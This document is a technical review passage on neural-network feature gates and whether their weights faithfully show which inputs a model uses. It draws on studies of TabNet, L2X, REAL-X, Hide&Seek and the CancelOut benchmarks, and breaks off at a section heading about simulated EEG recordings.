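Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that when features are copies of each other, it is unclear which one to select. To prove that random gates lead to the right subset, they assume that every feature in it adds information that all the others lack, which neither of two copies does. Jana and colleagues similarly assume that the matrix describing how the features vary together has a positive smallest eigenvalue. For standardised features with a correlation of $r$, this eigenvalue is $1 - r$, so exact copies violate the condition. With a correlation of 0.9, their theorem still applies, but its bound on the squared error is ten times as large as for independent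 features.

The breast cancer results show that a gate can close on a feature that is relevant to the outcome. The 221 features included 16 genes from a test that doctors use to choose treatments, and Yamada and colleagues chose them because they were known to be relevant to survival. The network kept only two features, so it closed the gates on at least 14 of these genes. Presumably the genes carried overlapping information, or improved the predictions too little to offset the penalty.

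### Penalty strength and repeated runs

A relevant feature's gate can close even when no other feature can replace it, if the penalty $\lambda$ per open gate is high enough. Dropping $x_3$ from the example raises the squared error by 0.09 and lowers the penalty by $\lambda$. If the penalty counts open gates exactly, the best model therefore closes the gate on $x_3$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.09. It closes the gate on the last remaining copy of $x_1$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

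Yamada and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10 on a dataset with five useful features, 15 mixtures of those five and 480 useless ones. The method selected only relevant features over a wide range of penalties, and exactly five over another wide range. That is reassuring, but real data may not have such a sharp divide between useful and useless features. Their software divides $\lambda$ by the number of features, so a list of closed gates is hard to interpret without the penalty per gate, which at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.1 with ten features and 0.002 with 500.

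*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes a method that learns a probability of keeping each feature. Its selection also depends on the penalty. On a dataset with 47 features, a weak penalty kept all of them and a strong one removed most. At a fixed penalty, five random starts gave nearly identical probabilities.

Other gates are less stable. Guan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Exploration in Neural Feature Selection for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, describe a problem they call "gating overfitting", in which the network's weights adapt to whichever gates are open. Closing one of those gates then raises the loss, even if another set of features would work better after more training. When they selected six of 22 features for predicting clicks on advertisements, one type of model had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.756 over five runs,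 with a standard deviation of 0.029. Choosing features at random gave 0.743. Training several sets of gates on the same network, with one set chosen at random for each step, raised the average to 0.776 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.001.

In the same study, Gumbel-sigmoid gates did worse than simple on/off gates in five of six comparisons. However, the temperature was between 0.001 and 0.0001, where only about one draw in 400 or fewer passes a useful gradient to a gate near $w = 0$. (Guan and colleagues say that other temperature schedules gave similar results.)

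Two runs with similar accuracy may select different features. The Jaccard index measures their overlap by dividing the number of features that both runs selected by the number that at least one selected. In the duplicated-feature example, two runs that keep different copies have an index of only 1/3, although both models are perfect. If each run picks a copy at random, the average index is 2/3. A feature that appears in only half of the runs may therefore just have a good substitute. *EntryPrune* (2024), which randomly brings features back into a network during training, found that less randomness made the selected sets more consistent but the models less accurate, so consistency is not always worth maximising.

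Retraining from new random starts also leaves the data unchanged. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, resampling each dataset 25 times and measuring how much the selected features change. On its scale, random selection scores about 0 and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The paper compares 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets, but none of them is a neural gate.

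## Gates computed from the inputs themselves

If a feature's gate is fixed and closed, the network does not use that feature. A closed gate does not prove this when the network computes its gates separately for each case, because the feature can still change the gates on other features.

In the hospital example, a small extra network computes $w_1(x)$, $w_2(x)$ and $w_3(x)$ from all three of a patient's features, and the main network $F$ receives the gated features:

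$$f(x) = F\big(g_1(x)\,x_1,\; g_2(x)\,x_2,\; g_3(x)\,x_3\big), \qquad g_j(x) = \sigma(w_j(x)).$$

Gradient descent trains both networks together on the same loss. This design is attractive because the model can use different features for different patients.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer and TabNet

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the forecasting network that Rasiya Koya and Roy later used for river flow. The network turns each input variable into a vector. In a selection layer, a small network computes one softmax weight per variable from all the vectors together, and each vector also passes through its own small network. The layer outputs the weighted sum of the processed vectors. Unchanging inputs, past inputs and known future inputs each have a separate selection layer, so the weights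 sum to one within each group.

Lim and colleagues collect these weights over the test data and report their percentiles as "variable importance". They conclude that the network picks out the inputs that intuitively matter, such as past sales when it forecasts a shop's sales. This is a judgement of plausibility, which isn't enough to show that the network relies on those inputs. In the electricity data, for example, the customer's identity is the only unchanging input, and its weight is always 1.000. A softmax over one input always gives 1, so the weight would be the same even if the customer's identity had no effect on the forecasts.

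When Lim and colleagues forecast stock market volatility, the weight on the future month had a median of 0.055, but its 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.008 and 0.713. Some of the inputs must be causing these swings, but the importance table doesn't count this effect. The swings may also be useful, since replacing the computed weights with trainable ones that didn't depend on the inputs raised the loss for forecasts of the 90th percentile by about 4% on average over their four datasets.

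*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) works in several steps and multiplies the features by a new mask at each one. The masks can contain exact zeros because TabNet computes them with sparsemax, a function that replaces a list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while a softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The scores at each step depend on the output of the step before, and a further factor lowers them for features that earlier steps have used. To measure each feature's overall importance, Arık and Pfister add up the masks, weighting each step by the size of its output.

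*TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning* states that a feature with a mask of zero should have "no contribution to the decision" at that step. This is true of the feature's own masked value, but the feature can still affect the decision through the masks, which are computed from the features. The first mask has to come from unmasked features because there is no earlier mask. The paper also states that the mask would correspond to importance if a step were linear. Like CancelOut's theorem, this overlooks the downstream weights.

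### Two routes to the output

The product rule separates the two ways in which a feature affects the output. Let $F_k$ be the slope of $F$ with respect to the $k$-th gated feature. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = g_j\,F_j \;+\; \sum_k x_k\,F_k\,\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

The first term is the effect of the feature's own gated value. The sum is the feature's effect through all the gates, including its own. A ranking by $g_j$ leaves out the sum, which is zero for fixed gates but can be larger than the first term for computed gates.

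A small example shows how much this can matter. Take

$$f(x) = \sigma(10\,x_1)\,x_2.$$

Here $\sigma(10x_1)$ is the gate on $x_2$, and the main network outputs the gated $x_2$. When $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The main network never uses the gated value of $x_1$, so the gate on $x_1$ can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the predictions. Even a weak penalty on open gates would push the gate on $x_1$ to 0.

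The permutation test gives a very different result. If the two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the outcome equals $f(x)$, shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error by 0.42 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 0.92. The outcome's total variance is only 0.46. So a feature with a gate of 0 can have nearly half the permutation importance of the feature to which the gates assign all the importance.

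### Encoding the answer in the selection

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies computed gates that are either on or off. A selector network receives all the features and chooses some of them for each case. A predictor network then receives the chosen features, with a marker in place of the rest. Two popular methods, L2X and INVASE, train the two networks together. L2X users set the number of selected features in advance, while INVASE applies a penalty for each selected feature.

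Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to this training problem can be a useless explanation. The optimal networks select at most one feature per case if the features determine a case's class exactly, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with the number of selected features.

In the proof, the selector does the classification. It has access to all the features, so it can determine the class and then select feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. The predictor only needs a lookup table from the selected feature to the class, and doesn't use the feature's value. The predictions are perfect, and selecting more features would only raise the penalty. The explanation for a class 2 case is then "feature 2", regardless of what feature 2 measures.

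There are more than enough possible selections for this code. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are 785 ways to select at most one of them and 307,721 ways to select at most two. If the features don't determine the class exactly, different selections can stand for different probabilities. Jethani and colleagues prove a version of the result for this case.

They also show that this encoding happens in practice. They trained L2X to classify digits from a single selected pixel per image, and it was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. If the pixel were the same in every image, its being inked or blank could only divide the images into two groups, and guesses based on it would be right for little more than a fifth of the digits at best. The position of the selected pixel must therefore have conveyed the answer. *A Comprehensive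 and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes encoding as very common when the two networks train together.

### Features that decide which others matter

The second lemma concerns what Jethani and colleagues call control-flow features, which only determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk of dying if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if troponin is normal.

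A selector can use the troponin level to choose either the heart imaging or the X-ray. That choice indicates which branch applies, so the predictor can use the right formula without receiving the troponin level. Selecting troponin too would raise the penalty without improving the prediction. The optimal solution therefore leaves troponin out for every patient, even though it affects every prediction. The lemma assumes that each branch uses a different set of features.

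To test this, Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets with 11 features, in which the sign of $x_{11}$ decides which of two groups of features produces the label. L2X selected $x_{11}$ in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. The correct rate is 100%, since $x_{11}$ matters in every case, but the lemma predicts 0%. They attribute the selections above 0% to imperfect training in INVASE and, in L2X, to the user setting how many features to select, which can leave selections to spare.

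*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves that the branches don't need to use different features. Suppose the outcome is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. The selector can omit $x_1$ whenever it is positive, and the predictor can treat a missing $x_1$ as positive. The predictions are still perfect, but $x_1$ counts as unimportant in half the cases. In general, the selector and predictor can omit such a "switch feature" at least as often as it falls in its most common range.

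For the three datasets with $x_{11}$, this gives 50%. In Ellinson and colleagues' runs, INVASE identified the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. The match is partly luck. When they repeated the experiment with correlated features, single runs of INVASE identified the switch between 6% and 84% of the time, averaged over the three datasets. They point out that the theorem shows such a solution exists and has a lower loss, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

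### Training the predictor on random masks

Encoding works only if the predictor learns the code. Jethani and colleagues prevent this in REAL-X by training the predictor on random masks, which keep each feature with probability 1/2 regardless of the case. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor has to use the values of the features it receives. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor predict the label.

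EVAL-X uses the same idea to test selections from any method. It trains a separate network on random masks and measures how well that network predicts from the selected features. Retraining a network on the selected features wouldn't be a good test, because the new network could learn the code as well. On the handwritten digits, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
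|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X also selected $x_{11}$ in every case of the three artificial datasets, but it made more false selections. These were 3% to 11% of the features it selected, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE. Two radiologists compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays and strongly preferred those from REAL-X, though their preference measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

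EVAL-X somewhat favours REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of exactly this kind. Both also depend on a network that gives good predictions for unfamiliar selections. With 784 pixels, a random mask keeps 392 on average and practically never fewer than 300. L2X's single pixel is nothing like the inputs on which the EVAL-X network trained, so the 11.4% may be partly due to this. (The true figure for a single pixel would still be nowhere near 96%.)

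Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial datasets, where they could train a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets of the 11 features. EVAL-X scores were slightly lower than those from the separate networks, but REAL-X ranked first on all three datasets under both methods. This is reassuring for 11 features, but the same check is infeasible for 784 because there are too many subsets to train a network for each.

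Random masks don't remove every form of encoding either. Suppose five yes/no features each match the label 70% of the time, independently of each other. The majority of the five is right 84% of the time. If a selector finds the majority and selects one feature that agrees with it, a predictor that predicts the label from that feature is equally accurate. EVAL-X would then report 84% accuracy from one feature per case, even though each feature alone is only 70% accurate. The extra accuracy comes from the selector's choice of feature, not from a code used by the predictor.

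### Locally sparse networks

*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) adapts the stochastic gates of Yamada and colleagues to individual cases. Its method, LSPIN, uses a gating network to compute the gate parameters for each patient. One penalty discourages open gates, and a second discourages giving similar patients different gates. After training, most gates are at 0 or 1.

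The method predicts well from small datasets. LLSPIN, a version with a linear predictor, had the best median rank for accuracy among 13 methods on six datasets. However, the gating and prediction networks train together, which allows encoding.

Some of the results look suspicious for this reason. On the handwritten digits, LLSPIN reached 98.3% accuracy with a median of seven pixels per image. An ordinary linear classifier gets about 92% with all 784 pixels, so the gating network must be doing much of the classification. On TOX-171, a dataset with four classes and 5,748 features, LSPIN reached 90.3% accuracy with a median of one feature per case, while the lasso reached 87.7% with 49 features.

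Yang and colleagues cite some of these results as evidence of good explanations. For example, k-means, which groups images by similarity without using their labels, recovers the digits with over 96% accuracy after gating, up from about 55%. But if the gating network opens different pixels for different digits, the masks alone could make the groups easy to find. The penalty for differing gates doesn't rule this out, since images of the same digit tend to be similar and can share a mask. Yang and colleagues do suspect encoding in TabNet, which classified the digits accurately while selecting several blank pixels. Testing LSPIN's selections with EVAL-X would help show whether they also encode the digit.

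### Replacing features with values from other cases

Ellinson and colleagues argue that the drawbacks of REAL-X's protection are too great. The predictor must handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. But the selector tends to choose small subsets, which are rare among random masks. With 11 features, only about 3% of random masks keep two or fewer.

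They point out that REAL-X predicted best when it kept the most features, and that its predictions quickly got worse as the penalty rose. Unfamiliar inputs would explain this, but so would the loss of useful features, so the evidence doesn't establish which was the cause.

Their own method, Hide&Seek, trains both networks together again. A network with a sigmoid output computes a soft mask $m_j$ for each feature, and the predictor receives

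$$z_j = m_j\,x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the feature's value from a randomly chosen case. SAND similarly fills the gap with noise, but its gates are fixed. With a mask of 0, the predictor receives an ordinary-looking value instead of a recognisable marker, so it is hard to tell that the feature is missing. The penalty on the masks starts near zero and grows during training, which gives the networks time to learn to predict before they have to give up features.

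On the three datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified $x_{11}$ in a median of 100% of cases. Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of all the relevant features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were false. REAL-X found 88% to 98%, and 4% to 15% of its selections were false. Hide&Seek took about five seconds to run and REAL-X took about 76. Hide&Seek's advantage in selection mostly disappeared when Ellinson and colleagues added 89 useless features. On the F1 score, which penalizes both missed features and false selections and has a maximum of 100, Hide&Seek then scored 66 to 77, depending on the dataset, and REAL-X scored 68 on each.

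Ellinson and colleagues prove that no information can leak through the mask if the mask is on/off and the replacement values come from cases that match the selected features. Hide&Seek meets neither condition. It uses soft masks and draws the replacements independently of the other features, which can produce the same impossible combinations as shuffling. A predictor could in principle learn to recognise these combinations, but that doesn't seem to have happened in their tests, where Hide&Seek still identified the switch in over 99% of cases with correlations as high as 0.9.

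### From on/off masks to soft gates

The gates in *HealthPrism* and the Temporal Fusion Transformer are soft, and only part of the theory for on/off masks applies to them.

A single soft gate can encode a number rather than just a yes or no. Suppose the gating network estimates a patient's readmission risk $p$ from age alone, and sets the gate on blood pressure to $50p/x_2$, where $x_2$ is the blood pressure in millimetres of mercury. For a patient with an estimated risk of 0.4 and a blood pressure of 125, the gate is 0.16 and the gated value is 20. The main network divides by 50 and gets back 0.4. Blood pressure cancels out, so every prediction depends only on age, but the only gate that affects the predictions is the one on blood pressure. This is harder with standardised features, because a gate can't change a feature's sign or turn a value of 0 into anything else.

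It is less clear that training would favor such a solution. The proofs rely on a penalty for each selected feature, and many soft gates have no penalty. Without one, encoding is still possible but has no advantage over using the features directly. Soft gates also let every feature through at some strength, so the main network can usually use a feature's value directly. If the penalty is on the size of the gates, rescaling can lower it without leaving out any features.

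The result on control-flow features carries over better to soft gates. If a feature affects the output only through other features' gates, as $x_1$ does in $\sigma(10x_1)\,x_2$, closing its own gate doesn't reduce accuracy, and any penalty that increases with gate size will close it. We can't infer how often this happens with soft gates from the percentages for L2X and INVASE, because those methods either keep or drop each feature.

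Soft masks also weaken the protection in Hide&Seek. Take a yes/no feature with the values 1 and −1 and a mask of 0.1, so that 90% of what the predictor receives comes from another case:

| Feature | Replacement | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

All four results differ, so a sufficiently flexible predictor can recover the feature without error. Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as important only if its mask is above 0.5, so they would call this one unimportant.

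## Gate rankings tested where the relevant inputs are known

Researchers can test gate rankings on synthetic data, where they know which features are relevant, by training a gated network and counting how many of those features get the largest gates. Hospital records and census data don't allow this check, because nobody knows for certain which of their features matter.

A low count can mean that the network learned the rule but its gates misrepresent which inputs it uses, or that it never learned the rule. In the second case the network may rely on noise, and *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* points out that a ranking based on such a network will give noise high importance. Synthetic tests therefore measure how well gates discover relevant features, and they are evidence about faithfulness only if one also knows how well the network predicts.

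A model can even be right to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose one sensor records a patient's heartbeat plus electrical hum, a second records only the hum, and the diagnosis depends on the heartbeat. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. Statisticians call the second reading a suppressor variable, and a benchmark could easily count it as noise.

### Rings and XOR

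The largest test of CancelOut's gates comes from a group in Leuven and Turin. They first reported results in 2023, in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, and a revised version followed from Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*. Each dataset has 1,000 cases, half of them positive. There are five tasks:

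- **RING** has two relevant features, which give the position of a point in a square. The label is positive if the point lies in a ring around the centre.
- **XOR** ("exclusive or") also has two. The label is positive if exactly one of them is above 0.5. Half of the cases with a high first feature are positive, and so are half of those with a low one, so neither feature is any use without the other.
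- **RING+XOR** has four, and the label is positive if either rule says so.
- **RING+XOR+SUM** adds two features that make the label positive when their sum, plus some random noise, is large.
- **The causal graph** has seven features that cause the label and 74 that only correlate with it through indirect links, such as a shared cause.

For the first four tasks, Passemiers and colleagues added random features, up to 2,048 features in total. A method's score is the share of the $p$ relevant features that it ranks in its top $p$, averaged over the different numbers of features and over six training splits.

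These averages look better than they should, because they include runs without any random features, in which every ranking scores 100%. Ranking the features at random would score about 18% on RING and XOR, 20% on RING+XOR and 25% on RING+XOR+SUM. The results, in percent, are:

| | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid CancelOut, 2023 | 21.2 | 67.4 | 35.8 | 58.6 | 16.7 |
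| Sigmoid CancelOut, 2024 | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 16.7 |
| Softmax CancelOut, 2023 | 14.4 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 2.4 |
| Softmax CancelOut, 2024 | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Slopes in a similar network without gates, 2024 | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| Shuffling in a similar network without gates, 2024 | 30.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 11.9 |
| Random forest, both years | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |

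The "slopes" are saliency maps, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature.

In the 2023 results, sigmoid gates were barely better than guessing on RING. Across all sizes and splits, they correctly filled 28 of the 132 places for relevant features, while a random ranking would fill about 24. They did much better on XOR, scoring 67%, which is roughly the score that perfect rankings with up to 128 features and almost random rankings beyond that would produce.

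The random forest found both RING features every time, even among 2,048, so the 1,000 cases contain enough information to solve the task. It did worse than the sigmoid gates on XOR because a decision tree chooses one feature at a time, and the first split on an XOR feature does not help separate the classes.

The comparison with the network without gates is more informative, because shuffling a feature directly tests whether a network depends on it. In 2024, shuffling found no more of the relevant features than the gates did, which suggests that the rankings failed mostly because of what the networks had learned. On RING, every model except the random forest predicted new cases at close to chance level once there were more than 32 features. A network that predicts at chance level has learned nothing true about the labels, so there is no reason to expect its most influential features to be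 the relevant ones.

The same is true of the causal graph. The gated network's area under the ROC curve was 56% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, when guessing gives 50%, and its gates found slightly more than one of the seven causes. The random forest reached 75% but found only one and a half causes on average. A classifier gains nothing by preferring a cause to a correlated feature that predicts equally well, so it can predict well without finding the causes.

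These results don't rule out misleading gate rankings. Passemiers and colleagues applied the shuffling test only to the network without gates, so we don't know whether the gated network relied on the features that its gates ranked highest. Shuffling the features in the gated network too would have separated the two explanations with little extra work.

### Why the softmax gates did worse

One likely reason for the poor softmax results is the starting point. All the gates start out equal, and softmax gates must sum to one, so with 2,048 features each one starts at about 0.0005. The rest of the network then receives almost nothing. A sigmoid gate starts at 0.73 however many features there are. (The softmax version also had no penalty on the gates, so the comparison isn't only between the two functions.)

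Passemiers and colleagues found that the softmax version performed much better when they put layer normalization, which rescales the values a layer passes on, between the gates and the network. They left it out of the benchmark because rescaling the features would make the gate values uninterpretable. This concern is sensible, and it also applies to the benchmarked version, because the next layer's weights can rescale each feature too.

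Between 2023 and 2024, the sigmoid gates' scores rose by 13 points on RING and fell by 7 on XOR, while the random forest's scores stayed the same. One of the settings that changed was the L2 penalty on the network's parameters, which was a thousand times weaker in 2024. Such penalties affect both the sizes of the gates and what the network learns. The scores for slopes also changed (from 25.8% to 31.8% on RING), so we can't tell which effect was responsible.

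### Less artificial data

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) criticise benchmarks that rely on toy synthetic datasets in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*. Their objection has some force here, because real data rarely contain two features that are useful only in combination, hidden among two thousand irrelevant ones.

Passemiers and colleagues added 11 established datasets in 2024. They kept the top features from each method and measured how well a random forest predicted from them. Sigmoid CancelOut had the fifth-best average rank of 21 methods, which makes it look considerably better than its results on RING do. But on most of these datasets the methods were nearly tied, often differing only in the third decimal place, so the average ranks depend largely on tiny differences.

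Madelon, the artificial dataset that also gave SAND trouble, is the only dataset here that clearly separates the methods, and the gates did poorly on it. Only 20 of its 500 features are relevant, and many of those are combinations of others. On a combined accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the features from sigmoid CancelOut gave 0.697, those from softmax CancelOut 0.742, and those that the random forest picked for itself 0.965.

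### A forecaster that learned its task

Poor prediction can't explain every failure. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) tested the variable-selection weights of the Temporal Fusion Transformer on artificial electricity data in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. The load follows daily, weekly and yearly cycles, and also depends on holidays and an invented "multiplier" that strengthens or weakens the daily pattern. Two other inputs are pure noise. The researchers calculated each input's true importance by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data.

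The network learned the task well from 100,000 training examples. Its typical forecast error was 0.059, the same as a standard Transformer's and far below the 0.152 from repeating last week's values.

Hertel and colleagues report that its weights still didn't resemble the true importances, whether they used the weights on past inputs, the weights on future inputs, or a linear combination of the two. The noise inputs also received weight, but some was unavoidable because a softmax can't produce a weight of exactly 0.

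This is better evidence against reading the weights as importance than anything in the XOR and RING results, but the true importances describe the process that generated the data, and a network can forecast equally well by using different inputs. For example, much of the season can be inferred from last week's load, so a network may have little need for the month. This may be why SHAPformer, the forecaster that Hertel and colleagues introduce in the same paper, underestimated the month's importance although its forecasts were about as accurate. Even SHAP values calculated by shuffling for a standard Transformer differed from the true importances for past load, hour and day of the week. Hertel and colleagues didn't calculate SHAP values for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which would have shown whether its weights at least described how that network used its inputs.

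### TabNet's masks on synthetic tasks

The most encouraging results come from TabNet, whose masks are gates computed separately for each case. Arık and Pfister tested it on six synthetic tasks with 11 features. In Syn2, the label depends only on features 3 to 6. In Syn4, feature 11 determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6.

On Syn2, the combined masks were almost zero for all the irrelevant features. On Syn4, they were almost zero for the features outside the two groups, and one mask concentrated on feature 11. Feature 11 is a control-flow feature, a kind that L2X and INVASE often missed.

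A footnote weakens this considerably. Arık and Pfister trained the models behind these images on 10 million cases, instead of the 10,000 used for the accuracy results, because this gave sharper masks. The larger set has about 900,000 cases per feature, compared with about half a case per feature in the hardest runs of the RING and XOR benchmark.

The accuracy results do suggest that TabNet could mostly ignore the irrelevant features with 10,000 cases as well. Its area under the curve on Syn2 was 0.892, compared with 0.789 for an ordinary network given all 11 features and 0.873 for one given only the relevant ones. On Syn4 the three figures were 0.776, 0.558 and 0.774. But people use the masks to judge which features a model relies on, and a model can ignore a feature without its mask showing this clearly.

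In *InterpreTabNet*, Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found TabNet's masks less clear on synthetic data of the same kind. The four relevant features stood out less in TabNet than in their own variant, which rewards differences between the masks at successive steps. They compared the masks by eye and chose the strength of this reward partly by how the masks looked, with criteria such as a minimum of two or three important features. Tuning of this kind will tend to produce tidy masks whether or not the model's reasoning is tidy. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the tidier masks came with a drop in accuracy from 99.9% to 96.6%.

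*A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024) also reports success with attention weights. In its network, sTabNet, the weights separated important features from noise on simulated and real data, and removing a feature with a high weight sharply reduced performance. These results support the top of the ranking but don't test the order of the features below.

### Agreement with SHAP on census data

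Arık and Pfister also compared TabNet with SHAP on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The correct feature ranking is not known for this data, so the comparison tests only whether the two methods agree. They call the rankings consistent. Their list of 12 features gives a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Both methods ranked age first, but SHAP ranked marital status second and TabNet ranked it ninth.

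A later comparison on the same dataset gave a very different result. For 750 randomly chosen people, TabNet's masks had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with values from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by trying many subsets of features. The attention weights of two other networks, TabTransformer and SAINT, correlated no better, with coefficients between −0.04 and 0.01.

Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The 0.64 compares two overall feature rankings, and Arık and Pfister took the SHAP ranking from earlier work on other models. The 0.07 compares explanations of individual predictions. A mask could be roughly right about which features matter in general and still be little help in explaining why the model classified a particular person as a high earner. In the same later tests, TabNet's overall ranking did comparatively well when researchers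 removed features in order and retrained, which fits this reading.

A low correlation with KernelSHAP doesn't prove that the masks are wrong, since impossible combinations of inputs can distort KernelSHAP's scores. We should also expect some disagreement because a feature can affect the output through the masks on other features, and KernelSHAP includes that effect but the feature's own mask doesn't.

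### When gates find the relevant features

The number of cases per feature seems to matter most. Passemiers and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 1,000 cases with random labels and found that 64 noise features were enough for it to fit the training data. Sigmoid gates barely reduced this overfitting. Noise features can also look useful by chance. With 2,000 of them and 1,000 cases, the one most correlated with the label will typically have a correlation of about 0.11, while each XOR feature has a true correlation of 0.

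Better settings didn't make up for having too little data. An automatic search over the number of layers, learning rate, penalties and other settings, given 12 hours per dataset, still left the ordinary network at 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR. Scarce data may also make the selection less repeatable. *A weight-sharing Bayesian neural network for consistent feature selection* compares three methods over ten runs each on four real datasets, including cancer gene expression, and stochastic gates selected features least consistently.

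The relevant inputs are also easier to find when the rule suits the network. The networks in the benchmark build their predictions from flat pieces, which fit the straight boundaries of XOR better than the curved ones of RING. Features whose effects add up are easier still. Passemiers and colleagues observe that most models picked up the two SUM features, which probably explains much of the improvement in the sigmoid gates' score from RING+XOR to RING+XOR+SUM.

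The relevant features should also lack close substitutes. In the successful TabNet tests, no irrelevant feature could substitute for a relevant one. The causal graph contains many such substitutes, and no method did well on it.

Even when all these conditions hold, the evidence is about separating relevant features from irrelevant ones. The TabNet images show masks near zero for noise and above zero for the rest, but they don't show whether a feature with twice the mask matters twice as much, or even matters more. Hertel and colleagues did test graded importance, with plenty of data and an accurate network, and the weights failed to reflect it. The mushroom data hint at the same problem. Smell alone identifies edible mushrooms with over 98.5% accuracy, and TabNet correctly ranks it first, but gives it only 43% of the total importance. The other 57% goes to features that can add at most 1.5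 percentage points of accuracy. TabNet may use those features as substitutes for smell, but the 43% is not smell's share of what is needed to predict well.

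## Gate weights compared with retraining without each input

In 2019, language-processing researchers debated a similar question about attention, which computes a softmax weight for every word and adds up the words' internal vectors in those proportions. People often displayed these weights as an explanation of a network's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the weights with how much deleting each word changed a trained model's output. For networks that process the whole text in both directions before applying attention, the average rank correlation was 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. The paper also found very different sets of weights that gave nearly the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) set the largest attention weight in trained classifiers to zero, and the predicted class stayed the same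 at least 84% of the time on each of four datasets. It concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the low correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text, without the part of the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with different attention. This worked to some extent, but the new weights were less extreme, and a simpler model that had to use them mostly performed poorly. They argued that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

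Deshmukh and colleagues present their EEG result as an extension of this work to a new setting, but they compared their gates with retraining, which measures whether a model needs the information at all. Deleting a word from a trained model's input instead measures how much that particular model depends on the word.

### The simulated recordings

EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Simulators can turn physiological parameters, such as the connection strength between groups of neurons, into an artificial EEG signal. Researchers usually want to infer the parameters from a signal. In simulation-based inference, they run the simulator many times with known parameters and train a network to recover them from the simulated signals. The network outputs a probability distribution over the possible values, so users can see how uncertain an estimate is.

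Deshmukh and colleagues used the Jansen-Rit model, which simulates interacting populations of neurons. They varied four parameters: the connectivity between the populations, the input they receive from elsewhere, the timescale of their responses, and the synaptic gain, which ranged from 0.5 to 2. Each simulated recording had five electrodes and lasted three seconds. They also varied the amount of noise added to each recording so that the network wouldn't specialise in one level of data quality.

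The network received seven features of the signal at each electrode, or 35 numbers per recording. The features included:

- total signal power
- spectral slope, which describes how power changes with frequency
- Hjorth complexity, which compares the signal's shape with a pure sine wave
- skewness and kurtosis, which describe the asymmetry and the tails of the signal's distribution

For each recording, a gating network computed seven gates from these inputs. Each gate multiplied one feature at all five electrodes. Deshmukh and colleagues used seven gates rather than 35 to match the retraining, which removes a feature from all five electrodes at once. One version of the model had sigmoid gates and another had softmax gates. They trained the gates in both versions together with the rest of the network, with no penalty to push the gates towards zero.

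### Ninety training runs

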